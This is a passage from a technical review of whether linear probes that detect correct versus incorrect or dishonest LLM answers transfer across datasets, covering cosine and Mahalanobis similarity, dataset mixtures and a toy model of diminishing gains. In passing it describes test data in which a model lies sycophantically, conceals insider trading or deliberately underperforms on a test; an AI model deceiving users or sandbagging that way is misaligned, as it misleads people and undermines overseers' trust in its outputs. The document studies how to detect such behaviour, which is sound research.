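Yao and colleagues credit the diversity of OCRBench v2 for the better transfer of its probes, but they did not give the sources equal numbers of examples, and OCRBench v2 had over four times as many questions as SEED-Bench-2-Plus. The comparison with HierText is more informative, because HierText has about as many images as OCRBench v2 has questions, so its probes probably had a similar amount of training data. The HierText probes still transferred worse to both targets that the two sources share, on both models. This is consistent with an advantage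 for variety, but OCRBench v2 may instead contain more questions like those in the target datasets.

The scores are also modest. On EgoTextVQA, Qwen was wrong so often that rejecting every answer would have scored about 0.63, not far below the best transferred probe's 0.680. Comparing five sampled answers with one another needs no training, and its cut-off was chosen on OCRBench v2. Across the three targets, this method averaged 0.694 on Gemma, compared with 0.672 for the OCRBench v2 probe. On Qwen, it averaged 0.631 and the probe averaged 0.668.

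Training on a varied dataset may also make the choice of layer less important. Probes trained and tested on OCRBench v2 did well at most layers, while on the other three datasets accuracy rose towards the middle of the model and then fell. Yao and colleagues conclude that diverse training data let a probe pick up even a weak signal. The probe may instead be recognising the type of question. If a model reads single words well but makes mistakes with long documents, a probe can predict many errors by telling the two apart, and most layers probably contain that information. This success would not carry over to a dataset with only one type of question.

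Yang and colleagues' results with text also favour breadth. Their probe trained on MMLU did better on MATH than their probe trained on a mixture of two datasets, with about a tenth as many training questions. One broad dataset can therefore partly replace several narrow ones, and it needs only one set of reference answers and one grader.

Comparing datasets of equal size would test breadth better. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) built three datasets of similar size, about the countries that cities are in, the conditions that drugs treat, and the meanings of words. All three contain simple statements relating two things, with and without "not", so the subject changes while the sentence form stays roughly constant. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes on each dataset for 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, then tested them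 on the other two datasets.

In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's experiments, mean-difference probes and two other probes built to separate true from false transferred poorly. The change of subject explains only part of the low scores. Some statements concern invented cities, drugs and words and count as neither true nor false, and the probes often labelled these as true or false even on the dataset they were trained on. The main results show that transfer can be poor between datasets of similar size and form. Because they average over the three source datasets, they don't show whether probes transfer better from a dataset with a broader subject.

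### Mixtures with a fixed number of examples

Of the mixture experiments described so far, the one by Stacey and colleagues held the number of training examples constant, so having more examples can't explain its gains on short answers. It also partly separates the number of sources from their variety. Going from one dataset to several from a different task mainly changed the number of sources, and it helped Gemma more than Llama. Adding question-answering datasets made the mixture more varied, and this helped Llama more than Gemma.

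But the question-answering datasets also resemble the target. A wider mixture is more likely to include a dataset close to any given target. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the dataset most similar to the target in every mixture and varying only the others.

Liu and colleagues did not hold the total number of examples fixed when they increased the number of training tasks. Their claim that diversity matters more than volume is reasonable, but it relies on combining that experiment with the 10-example test. Neither experiment separates the effect of the number of datasets from the effect of their variety.

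The smaller comparisons have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues' mixture of TriviaQA and GSM8K had twice as many questions as GSM8K alone, and Cho and colleagues' three-dataset mixture may also have been larger than the single dataset they compared it with. Extra examples would tend to make mixing look better than it is. They can't easily explain cases where a single dataset did better, as TriviaQA did in Yang and colleagues' average for Qwen3 8B.

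The case for prioritizing variety over the number of examples is strongest for linear probes. Liu and colleagues tested 10 examples per dataset only with linear probes, and they suggest the result depends on the probes being linear. More flexible classifiers have many more weights to fit. The network Ji and colleagues used had about 90 million, so 10 examples per dataset would probably be far too few to train it.

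## Do different datasets give different probe directions?

A training mixture can help only if its datasets have something in common with the target. Azizian and colleagues argue that a model represents correctness along different directions for trivia, biology and arithmetic, so training on other tasks cannot provide the direction for a new one. Much of their evidence comes from comparing the weight vectors of trained probes.

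### Measuring the angle between two probes

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two probe directions θ_A and θ_B, it is

cos(θ_A, θ_B) = θ_A·θ_B / (‖θ_A‖ ‖θ_B‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two directions' matching entries. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between the directions. The result is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. For example, (3, −1) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 5/(3.16 × 2.24) ≈ 0.71, which is an angle of 45 degrees.

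Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, although in two dimensions they can easily form any angle. If both directions have length 1 and d entries, their cosine is the sum of the d products of matching entries. A typical entry is about 1/√d in size, so each product is about 1/d, and it is negative as often as positive. The products mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about √d × 1/d = 1/√d in size. For the 3,584 entries of Qwen 2.5 7B, that is 0.017, so about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.033 and 0.033.

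Unrelated directions therefore usually have a cosine near zero. Even a cosine of 0.3 is 18 times the typical size for a random pair.

Sampling error also lowers the cosine between probe directions, because each direction is estimated from a limited number of examples. Suppose two probes estimate the same direction, each with an error as long as the direction itself. The errors are unrelated, so they are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the true direction, and the two estimates have a cosine of only about 0.5. Comparing probes trained on separate halves of one dataset would show how large this effect is in practice.

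### The seven datasets of Azizian and colleagues

Azizian and colleagues compared the directions of their seven probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, all trained on the model's own answers. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes, which transferred well to each other's datasets, had a cosine above 0.7. The cosines were even lower for the other models.

The paper loosely calls directions with a cosine below 0.5 nearly orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and is about 30 times the typical size of the cosine between two random directions.

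For each transfer from one dataset to another, the team also compared the cosine with the AUROC lost relative to a probe trained on the target. Losses tended to be smaller when the directions were more similar. The correlation was 0.59, so the cosine accounts for about a third of the variation in the loss (R² = 0.35). The relationship is less certain than the p-value of 0.000038 suggests, because the 42 transfers among the seven datasets aren't independent. Each probe appears in many of the pairs, and there are only 21 different cosines because the cosine is the same in both directions. This symmetry also means that the cosine can't explain why transfer from one dataset to another may work better than the reverse.

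Azizian and colleagues say the difference in directions causes the lost performance. The correlation doesn't establish this, because two datasets with similar questions and formats would tend to have both similar directions and good transfer.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses mean-difference directions and reports a stronger correlation of 0.86 between cosine and transferred AUROC. But the correlation is based on only six transfers, and the paper uses absolute cosines, which treat opposite directions as identical.

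### Sparse probes, clusters and combinations

For further evidence, Azizian and colleagues compared which entries of the hidden state each probe used. They trained sparse probes by replacing logistic regression's penalty on squared weights with one on absolute weights, λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|. Unlike the squared penalty, which hardly affects weights that are already small, the absolute penalty pushes many of them to exactly zero. The sparse probes performed as well as the ordinary ones. Probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared over 30% of the entries they used, but most other pairs shared less than 15%.

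These overlaps need to be compared with the overlap between probes trained on the same dataset, which may also be well below 100%. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained classifiers on the same domain, the overlap was only 47%, although those classifiers selected from far more inputs.

The team then plotted the activations themselves with t-SNE, which places long vectors on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. Most tasks formed separate clusters. The three general-knowledge datasets mixed slightly, while biology and maths were clearly separate. Correct and incorrect answers were much less separated than the tasks were.

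However, separate clusters do not imply separate directions. Suppose trivia activations centre on (0, 0) and maths activations on (100, 0), and in both datasets correct answers lie one unit higher on the second axis than wrong ones. The clusters are far apart, but the same direction, (0, 1), separates correct from wrong answers in each. The map shows that a probe's scores could easily shift when the task changes, so a cut-off chosen on one task may not work on another. Whether the probe would fail to rank correct answers above wrong ones within each task can't be read from the map.

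A test that combined the directions gives better evidence. For each target, Azizian and colleagues required the probe direction to be a weighted sum of the directions from the other six tasks:

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

They chose the six weights using graded answers from the target. The resulting probe still did worse than an unrestricted probe trained on the target, so no weighted combination of the other six directions fully matched the best direction for the target. This test compares performance, so it doesn't depend on cosines. But each of the six directions is an estimate from one dataset, so the test can't rule out a common direction that none of them captured well.

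Azizian and colleagues also summed the parameters of all seven probes without further training, and the result worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. They take this as a sign that the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere. But seven directions that pointed the same way would also add up without interference, so the result is mainly evidence against directions that strongly oppose each other.

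### School science, biology and misconceptions

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found lower cosines than Azizian and colleagues did, but they used supplied answers. They took up to 50 questions from each of three datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), the high-school biology part of MMLU, and TruthfulQA. They scaled all activations to length 1, then computed a mean-difference direction for each dataset by comparing each correct answer with the average of the wrong answers to the same question.

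Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the highest cosine between any two directions was about 0.31, for ARC-Challenge and biology in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Gemma 2 2B, ARC-Challenge had a cosine of 0.30 with TruthfulQA and 0.25 with biology. All three pairs had cosines below 0.16 in absolute value in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and at most 0.10 in Llama 3.1 8B. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models keep independent representations of factual correctness and of the kind of truthfulness that TruthfulQA tests.

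They also tested how well they could pick the correct answer from a list using the ARC-Challenge direction. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| Target dataset | Source of the direction | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
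| MMLU biology | ARC-Challenge | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | ARC-Challenge | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | ARC-Challenge | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The results on TruthfulQA fit the geometric explanation. The ARC-Challenge direction was only a fraction as effective as TruthfulQA's own direction, and it helped most in Gemma, where the two directions were most similar.

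The results on biology do not fit this pattern. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the directions for ARC-Challenge and biology had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC-Challenge direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 points. The direction computed from biology questions did not raise it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to MMLU's small sets of practice questions, which have 10 to 30 questions per subject, some of them ambiguous. If they are right, the low cosine partly reflects a poor estimate of the biology direction, so it is weak evidence that the model represents correctness in biology separately.

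The ARC-Challenge direction's gain on world history is also hard to explain if each subject has its own direction. The common factor may be the multiple-choice format, but HellaSwag is also multiple-choice, and the direction made results worse there. HellaSwag asks for the most natural continuation of a text, so its "correct" answer is not a fact in the same sense.

### What a score below chance means

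An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe's ranking is informative but backwards. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.18, it ranks a random wrong answer above a random correct one 82% of the time, so reversing the sign of its direction would give an AUROC of 0.82. A user needs some graded answers from the target dataset to know to reverse the sign.

The low scores that Cho and colleagues got on HaluEval with TruthfulQA probes are reversals of this kind. The table sets them beside the AUROCs of probes trained on HaluEval itself, again with supplied answers:

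| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.266 | 0.977 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.215 | 0.985 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.472 | 0.982 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.181 | 0.992 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.325 | 0.986 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.237 | 0.984 |

The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had an absolute cosine of 0.08. Cho and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that HaluEval has its own correctness direction. But if the TruthfulQA direction were unrelated to correctness on HaluEval, it should score about 0.5 there. Its score of 0.18 indicates a strong negative relationship, which the cosine does not show.

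The scores in the right-hand column suggest that the HaluEval probes may not be detecting correctness. A probe on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scores 0.977 on HaluEval but only 0.579 on the science questions of SciQ. GPT-2 is unlikely to know so many of HaluEval's answers. More plausibly, HaluEval's wrong answers are written differently from its correct ones, for instance in length or style, and the probe detects the difference. If TruthfulQA had the opposite pattern, a probe trained on it would rank HaluEval's wrong answers above its correct ones. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as an explanation of their TruthfulQA results, where a probe using length alone scored 0.54, but that check doesn't cover HaluEval.

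A reversal can also come from the labels. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* includes a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements go against the user's expectation and count as lies. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth datasets. This mostly backwards ranking is expected, because the probe had learned to treat true statements as lies.

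### Weighting the comparison by how activations vary

Plain cosine similarity treats all directions in activation space alike, but activations vary far more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* estimates that the activations it studied in Llama 3.3 70B vary mainly along fewer than 100 or 200 directions, out of 8,192. A probe's weights along the remaining directions barely affect its scores. The training data also does little to determine those weights, so they can differ greatly between two probes and bring the cosine similarity closer to zero.

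The paper therefore uses a weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Its diagonal contains the variance of each entry of the activation vector, and its other cells contain the covariance of each pair of entries. If all entries had the same variance and were uncorrelated, the formula would reduce to the plain cosine.

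The weighted cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test answers. Its numerator is the covariance of those scores, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

Take activations with two entries, of which the first varies widely and the second hardly at all. Probe A has the direction (1, 5) and probe B has (5, −1). Their plain cosine is zero, because 1 × 5 + 5 × (−1) = 0. They give four answers the following scores:

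| Activation | Answer | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | Correct | 10.5 | 49.9 |
| (4, −0.1) | Correct | 3.5 | 20.1 |
| (−4, −0.1) | Wrong | −4.5 | −19.9 |
| (−10, 0.1) | Wrong | −9.5 | −50.1 |

Both probes rank the answers in the same order, with an AUROC of 1. The variance of the first entry is 58, that of the second is 0.01, and the two entries are uncorrelated. The weighted cosine is therefore

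(1 × 58 × 5 + 5 × 0.01 × (−1)) / (√58.25 × √1450.01) = 289.95 / 290.63 ≈ 0.998

Probe A puts most of its weight on the second entry, but that entry varies so little that the first still decides the ranking.

Two directions can also have a high plain cosine but rank answers differently. On the same four answers, the directions (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) give exactly opposite rankings, although their plain cosine is 0.98. Their weighted cosine is −0.97. A similar effect could produce a reversal like the one between TruthfulQA and HaluEval without a negative plain cosine.

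In the experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted cosine predicted AUROC after transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains. It barely differed between a probe trained on definitions and tested on empirical facts, which reached an AUROC of 0.99, and one trained on sycophantic answers and tested on definitions, which reached 0.60. The paper argues that the moderate correlation found by Azizian and colleagues also reflects a weakness of the measure.

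The near-perfect fit is partly expected, because a probe whose scores closely track those of a good target-trained probe must also separate correct from incorrect answers well. The relationship is exact when correct and incorrect answers have the same within-group covariance, Σ, and the target's own probe is the best possible linear one. The transferred probe's gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, in standard deviations, then equals the target probe's gap multiplied by the weighted cosine. For example, if the target's own probe separates the groups by 3 standard deviations and the weighted cosine is 0.5, the transferred probe separates them by 1.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86. At a weighted cosine of zero, it falls to 0.5.

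The team's own formula uses the covariance of all the test data together, so this argument applies only approximately to its results. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, R² was at least 0.957 for the weighted cosine and between 0.012 and 0.553 for the plain cosine.

The weighted cosine is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Computing it requires a probe trained on graded answers from the target, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a probe will work in a domain that has none. A developer who has graded answers could measure the transferred AUROC directly.

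### What a low cosine proves

Probes trained on two datasets can have a low plain cosine even if neither direction is domain-specific. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports five mutually orthogonal directions, each of which separated true from false in all the training domains. It found them by repeatedly training a probe, removing its direction from the activations and training again. A model can therefore carry the same information along several orthogonal directions, and two probes may learn different ones.

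Work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, supports the same caution. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors built by different methods for the same purpose. Some pairs had cosine similarities between −0.04 and 0.04 but still had comparable effects.

Training probes in thousands of dimensions doesn't inevitably produce low cosines, though. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compared probes trained on 16 datasets to separate human from machine writing. Their directions were highly similar within a benchmark and moderately similar across benchmarks, and the probes transferred well. The lower cosines for correctness probes may therefore reflect a real difference, but measuring it requires accounting for the variance of the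 activations.

One such comparison is to check whether the probes rank the same answers in a similar order. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) did this for probes trained to recognise rhetorical questions in two datasets, measuring the correlation between the two rankings and how much their top fifths and their bottom fifths overlapped. The probes' directions had cosines of around 0.2 to 0.4. Applying this check, or the weighted cosine, to the seven probes of Azizian and colleagues would show how much of the probes' apparent orthogonality affects the scores.

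Even if the rankings disagreed, subject matter might not be the reason. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* gives two possible explanations for low cosines between datasets. The datasets may contain different kinds of error, or they may differ in prompt templates, formatting and labelling conventions. The paper found that directions within a single dataset were largely shared, but this fits both explanations, since examples from one dataset usually have the same kinds of error and the same format. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found poor transfer between cities, drugs and word meanings even though their statements had much the same form in all three, which suggests that format isn't the whole explanation.

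The poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured doesn't depend on any of these geometric arguments. It is still uncertain whether the model lacks a common direction or the probes didn't isolate it. Suppose two probe directions each combine the same shared part with a local part twice as long, and the local parts are orthogonal to each other and to the shared part. The cosine between the two probes would be only 0.2, even though both contain the shared direction.

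## Is there a shared direction, and why might the gain level off early?

Azizian and colleagues conclude that a language model has several "geometries of truth", each tied to a task, and that no single direction works for all tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that directions of every degree of generality coexist. Some separate true from false in many domains, some in a group of related domains, and some in only one. A probe trained on one dataset learns a blend of these directions, so it can transfer badly even if a general direction exists.

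If domains share no part of a correctness direction, graded answers from other domains can't help with a new one, no matter how many a developer collects. If every domain's direction contains a common part, pooling training data across domains should strengthen that part relative to the rest, because only that part recurs.

Azizian and colleagues rely on the combination and summing tests from the previous section. The combination test shows that each target has something the other six directions lack. The spectrum hypothesis also predicts this, since it holds that domains have both general and specific directions, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two positions.

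### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

The evidence for coexisting directions comes mainly from Llama 3.3 70B. The team behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* assembled statements of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example of a true or acceptable statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
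| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four sets, with about 600 true and 600 false claims in each. It made the false ones by negating a true claim, changing a number or swapping a detail. The ethical set has 4,000 short examples from an existing collection of moral judgements. The team supplied each claim as if the probed model had written it in reply to a user, then averaged the activations over the reply's tokens.

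A sixth dataset, on sycophantic lying, uses the model's own answers. The team asked Llama science and maths questions and recorded its answers. They then asked the same questions again, adding a biography of an expert user who stated a preferred answer. If the model switched from its first answer to the user's, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. In the matching honest case, the user preferred the answer the model had first given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

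These labels record honesty, which differs from correctness because the model's first answer may be wrong. But the team also ran a version limited to questions the model had first answered correctly, where every sycophantic answer is also incorrect. The results were much the same, so they are relevant to correctness probes too.

The remaining data included the statements made by a model playing a dishonest person, described earlier, and three older benchmarks. In the benchmarks, the model conceals insider trading, deliberately does badly on a test, or plays a role that involves lying.

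Logistic-regression probes transferred well among the five kinds of truth but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and the dishonest-person statements. The team had chosen the layer and probe type based on how well probes transferred among the five kinds, which favours those transfers over transfers to sycophancy.

Training a model further can also change how much two domains share. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, before any training as a chat assistant, probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical reached 0.74 on sycophancy. In the chat versions, they reached only 0.62 and 0.59. The two Qwen models tested showed the same pattern, but only when the probes had a much stronger penalty on large weights.

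### What the joint probe shows

The probe the team trained on all the domains together roughly matched the best single-domain probe on each. They infer that a general direction exists and that the single-domain probes failed to find it. But the joint probe's training data included examples of sycophantic lying, so this result doesn't show whether training on the other domains alone would find that direction.

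A probe trained jointly on several domains can do well on all of them even if they share no direction. Suppose each of seven domains has its own direction, orthogonal to the others, that separates correct from incorrect answers by 6 standard deviations, with equal noise in every direction. A probe that uses the sum of the seven directions still separates the answers in each domain by 6/√7 ≈ 2.27 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.95. The same probe would score 0.5 on an eighth domain whose direction is orthogonal to the other seven.

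The paper suggests that a universal direction may be a superposition of specific ones. This would help explain the results of its steering experiment on Llama 8B, which added directions to the activations and compared the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer to factual questions. Domain-specific directions shifted the difference towards the correct answer by 0.05 on average, while the general direction shifted it towards the incorrect answer by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the odds between the two answers by about 5% and 7%. The questions were also purely factual, which would put a direction that mixes in sycophancy at a disadvantage.

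Transfer between single domains is better evidence of a shared direction, because the probe is trained on no data from the target domain. A probe trained on definitions reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, which is hard to explain unless the two domains share a direction. Sycophancy evidently shares much less with either.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* does not report a probe trained jointly on all domains but one and tested on the one left out. The nearest result is a score of 0.62 on sycophancy for probes trained on four kinds of truth, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this comes from one probe trained on all four or is an average over four separate probes. If it was one probe, then four varied domains were not enough to find the direction that joint training found.

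The three older benchmarks may be another held-out test. The paper's summary of its probe designs doesn't list them as training data, although its main text describes the joint probe as trained on all domains. If the team left them out, the joint probe's high scores there would be real transfer. But we would still learn little about the value of pooling, since probes trained on a single kind of truth already did well on most of these benchmarks.

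The best held-out evidence for a shared direction therefore remains the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which training on a broad mixture of datasets improved accuracy on all eight targets from unseen task families. If the correctness directions for different domains were completely independent, the mixture could have improved accuracy only by placing the probe's cut-off better.

### Removing the general directions first

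A general direction also works within each single domain, so a probe trained on one domain will tend to include it. To isolate what is specific, the team removed the general directions before looking for specific ones. Their method builds on iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes what it found. If v is a probe direction scaled to length 1, the method replaces every activation h with

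h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation h = (5, 0) has h·v = 3, and subtracting 3v gives (3.2, −2.4). After this step, every activation has a score of zero along v, so the next probe must use a different direction.

The procedure has two stages, with an intermediate step added to the first:

1. Repeat this cycle of training and deleting on all domains pooled. It gave the five orthogonal general directions mentioned in the previous section.
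2. Do the same for groups of domains that still share something. The team removed three directions for the four non-ethical kinds of truth, then six for the definitional, empirical and fictional kinds.
3. For each domain separately, train probes on what is left. This gave four specific directions per domain.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. Most of the specific directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

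The specific directions failed to transfer partly because the procedure had already removed whatever transferred. Their ability to predict truth in their own domains is more informative. How specific they look may depend on how many directions the procedure removed beforehand, and the paper gives inconsistent counts. The main text lists 14 removed before the last step, while the appendix gives 21 in one place and figures adding up to 22 in another.

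The five orthogonal general directions could also all be parts of one signal, the difference between the average true activation and the average false one. Removing a logistic-regression direction usually leaves some of that difference, which the next probe can use. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* removed the mean-difference direction itself, using supplied answers from three datasets, and the average AUROC over three models fell from 0.928 to 0.499. Once the averages are equal, a linear probe has almost nothing left to separate, so a drop this large is close to guaranteed.

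*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* looked for directions between the two extremes using another erasure method, LEACE, which removes all linear information about a chosen label while changing the activations as little as possible. It erased the information about one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains, but each lost the ability to transfer to some domains and kept it for others. If all domains shared only one part, erasing one domain should weaken the remaining transfers roughly equally. The uneven losses suggest that some domains share directions that others lack.

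The team then fitted a model that explains all the transfer scores using directions shared among subsets of domains. It gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, and little to directions shared by all domains or limited to one. However, the fit penalises the total number of directions. A direction shared by six domains counts only once but helps explain six sets of scores, so the method favours shared directions over domain-specific ones.

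### An illustration of levelling off

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* proposes building a detector for new domains from the directions of several reference datasets. The combination test by Azizian and colleagues made this easier by using the target's answers to set the weights. Without those answers, the simplest rule is to weight every source equally. A small model illustrates what this rule would achieve if each domain's direction had a shared part and a domain-specific part, but its numbers are not findings.

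Let the mean difference between correct and incorrect answers in domain i be

δᵢ = G + Sᵢ

Here G is the same in every domain and has length g. Sᵢ belongs to domain i alone, has length s, and is orthogonal to G and to every other domain's specific part. Around these averages, activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Averaging the mean differences of k sources gives the probe direction

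w = G + (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_k)/k

Because the specific parts are orthogonal, their average has length s/√k. It shrinks as sources are added, while G stays the same. In a new domain, only G contributes to the separation, so w·δ equals g². Dividing by the length of w gives the separation in standard deviations:

d = g² / √(g² + s²/k)

The difference between the scores of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one has a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is therefore

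AUROC = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(g² / √(2(g² + s²/k)))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table shows two cases, chosen so that a probe trained on the target scores the same in both.

| Sources | Equal parts (g = s = 1) | Specific part twice as long (g ≈ 0.63, s ≈ 1.26) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.579 |
| 2 | 0.718 | 0.602 |
| 3 | 0.730 | 0.615 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.647 |
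| 41 | 0.758 | 0.665 |
| No limit | 0.760 | 0.673 |
| Target itself | 0.841 | 0.841 |

With equal parts, the second and third sources together provide more than half of the improvement mixing can achieve. The next seven add 0.020, and the 31 after those add 0.008. Each new source helps mainly by diluting the parts specific to the others, and little of these parts remains after the first few sources.

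A probe trained on the mixture never performs as well as one trained on the target. None of the sources contain the part specific to the target, so adding more sources, or more examples from the same sources, can't raise the AUROC above Φ(g/√2).

The gain levels off later when the shared part is weaker. Getting within 5% of the greatest possible separation takes about 9.3 × (s/g)² sources, which is 10 when the parts are equal and 38 when the specific part is twice as long. In the model, the cosine between two domains' directions is g²/(g² + s²). *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports a cosine of about 0.12, which would correspond to a specific part 2.7 times as long as the shared one. With a target-trained AUROC of 0.841 as before, a mixture would then need 68 sources to get within 5%, and its AUROC would level off at about 0.64. Sampling error can lower a measured cosine, so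 the true number of sources may be smaller and the true plateau higher.

A curve that flattens after a few datasets would suggest a strong shared part. If there were no shared part, the curve would be flat at 0.5 from the start.

The model also helps interpret the two tests by Azizian and colleagues. With equal parts, the best combination of six other directions scores 0.744, well below the 0.841 of the target's own direction. The combination test would therefore give the same result they found, even though the domains in the model share a direction.

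Adding up all seven directions, including the target's, gives 0.775, slightly below the 0.841 scored by separate probes trained on each target. If the domains shared nothing and the noise were equal in all directions, the sum would score only 0.647, because each irrelevant direction adds random variation to the scores even when it is orthogonal to the target's.

This may be because the activations for one task hardly vary along the directions specific to other tasks. The clusters and sparse probes of the previous section make this plausible. Adding the biology direction would then do no harm on maths questions, because all maths answers would score nearly the same on it. But the task-specific part of a single source would do no harm on other tasks either, so one source would already reach 0.760 in the equal-parts case and extra sources would not raise AUROC.

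### Where the illustration breaks down

Some real domains are more closely related than others. Suppose one source has the same specific part as the target, as two very similar maths datasets might. A probe trained on that source alone would score 0.841. Averaging it with two unrelated sources would lower the score to 0.793, and with nine to 0.771. This could explain why Yang and colleagues found that adding TriviaQA to GSM8K never improved the probe's score on MATH. The order in which a developer adds sources then matters, and the score can jump when they add a related one.

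The model also can't produce an AUROC below 0.5, because it gives every domain the same G. But some real directions reverse, as when the probe trained on dishonest-person statements ranked ordinary truths mostly backwards. Adding more sources would not fix such a reversal. If the target contained the shared part with its sign flipped, the AUROC would be 0.309 with one source and 0.240 with a large mixture, because the mixture isolates the shared part more cleanly.

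Other reversals depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* studied simple factual statements with and without "not" in Llama 3.1 8B. It split the truth-related variation between a direction that keeps its meaning under negation and one that flips. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of that variation and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle of the model's 32 layers the stable one dominated. The g and s in the illustration therefore change with depth, so the same datasets can seem to share a lot or very little.

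Probes could tell true from false simple facts from early layers on, but for arithmetic and for counting within a list they could do so only in much later layers. A probe trained on a mixture of domains at one layer may therefore read some of them before the model has computed whether the statement is true. The conflicting results also come from different depths, as Azizian and colleagues probed late layers, while the probes on Llama 3.3 70B used layer 33, a little before the middle.

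Averaging mean differences is also the best rule only when noise is equal in all directions, and in hidden states it isn't. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, projecting onto the mean difference gave an average AUROC of 0.834 on the source dataset, close to the 0.841 in the illustration. A method that also accounts for how activations vary within each class reached 0.920, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached 0.952. The activations were not normally distributed either.

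Logistic regression doesn't necessarily average its sources. The answers it gets wrong or nearly wrong influence its direction most, so a domain it already separates well has little further effect. It can also give noisy features little weight, even if the mean difference along them is large. How quickly the gain levels off depends on these details, which the formula doesn't capture.

The illustration treats the target-trained probe as the best available because it assumes that every mean difference is known exactly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a counterexample on Llama 3.1 8B. When tested on MMLU, probes trained on simple factual statements generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself, even though the MMLU probes had 70% of the questions for training. Estimation error can cause this. If the estimate of the target's direction, which has length 1.41 in the illustration, included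 an orthogonal error of length 2, the target-trained probe would score 0.718, while a probe trained on ten accurately estimated sources would score 0.750.

Finally, the specific part may have nothing to do with correctness. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested how several kinds of detector transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD. Performance dropped substantially for all of them, and the paper's suggested explanation is that the detectors had learned cues peculiar to a task or dataset. The formula for transfer would be the same, since such cues average out like any other specific part. But part of the target-trained probe's lead would come from cues that could disappear when users phrase their questions differently, and a probe trained on a mixture would lose less by lacking them.

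## Do the results hold for the model's own answers, and what else could distort them?

The most encouraging results on dataset mixtures come from answers supplied to the model, while the most discouraging one comes from answers the model generated itself. A deployed probe has to judge the model's own answers, so the encouraging results may not carry over.

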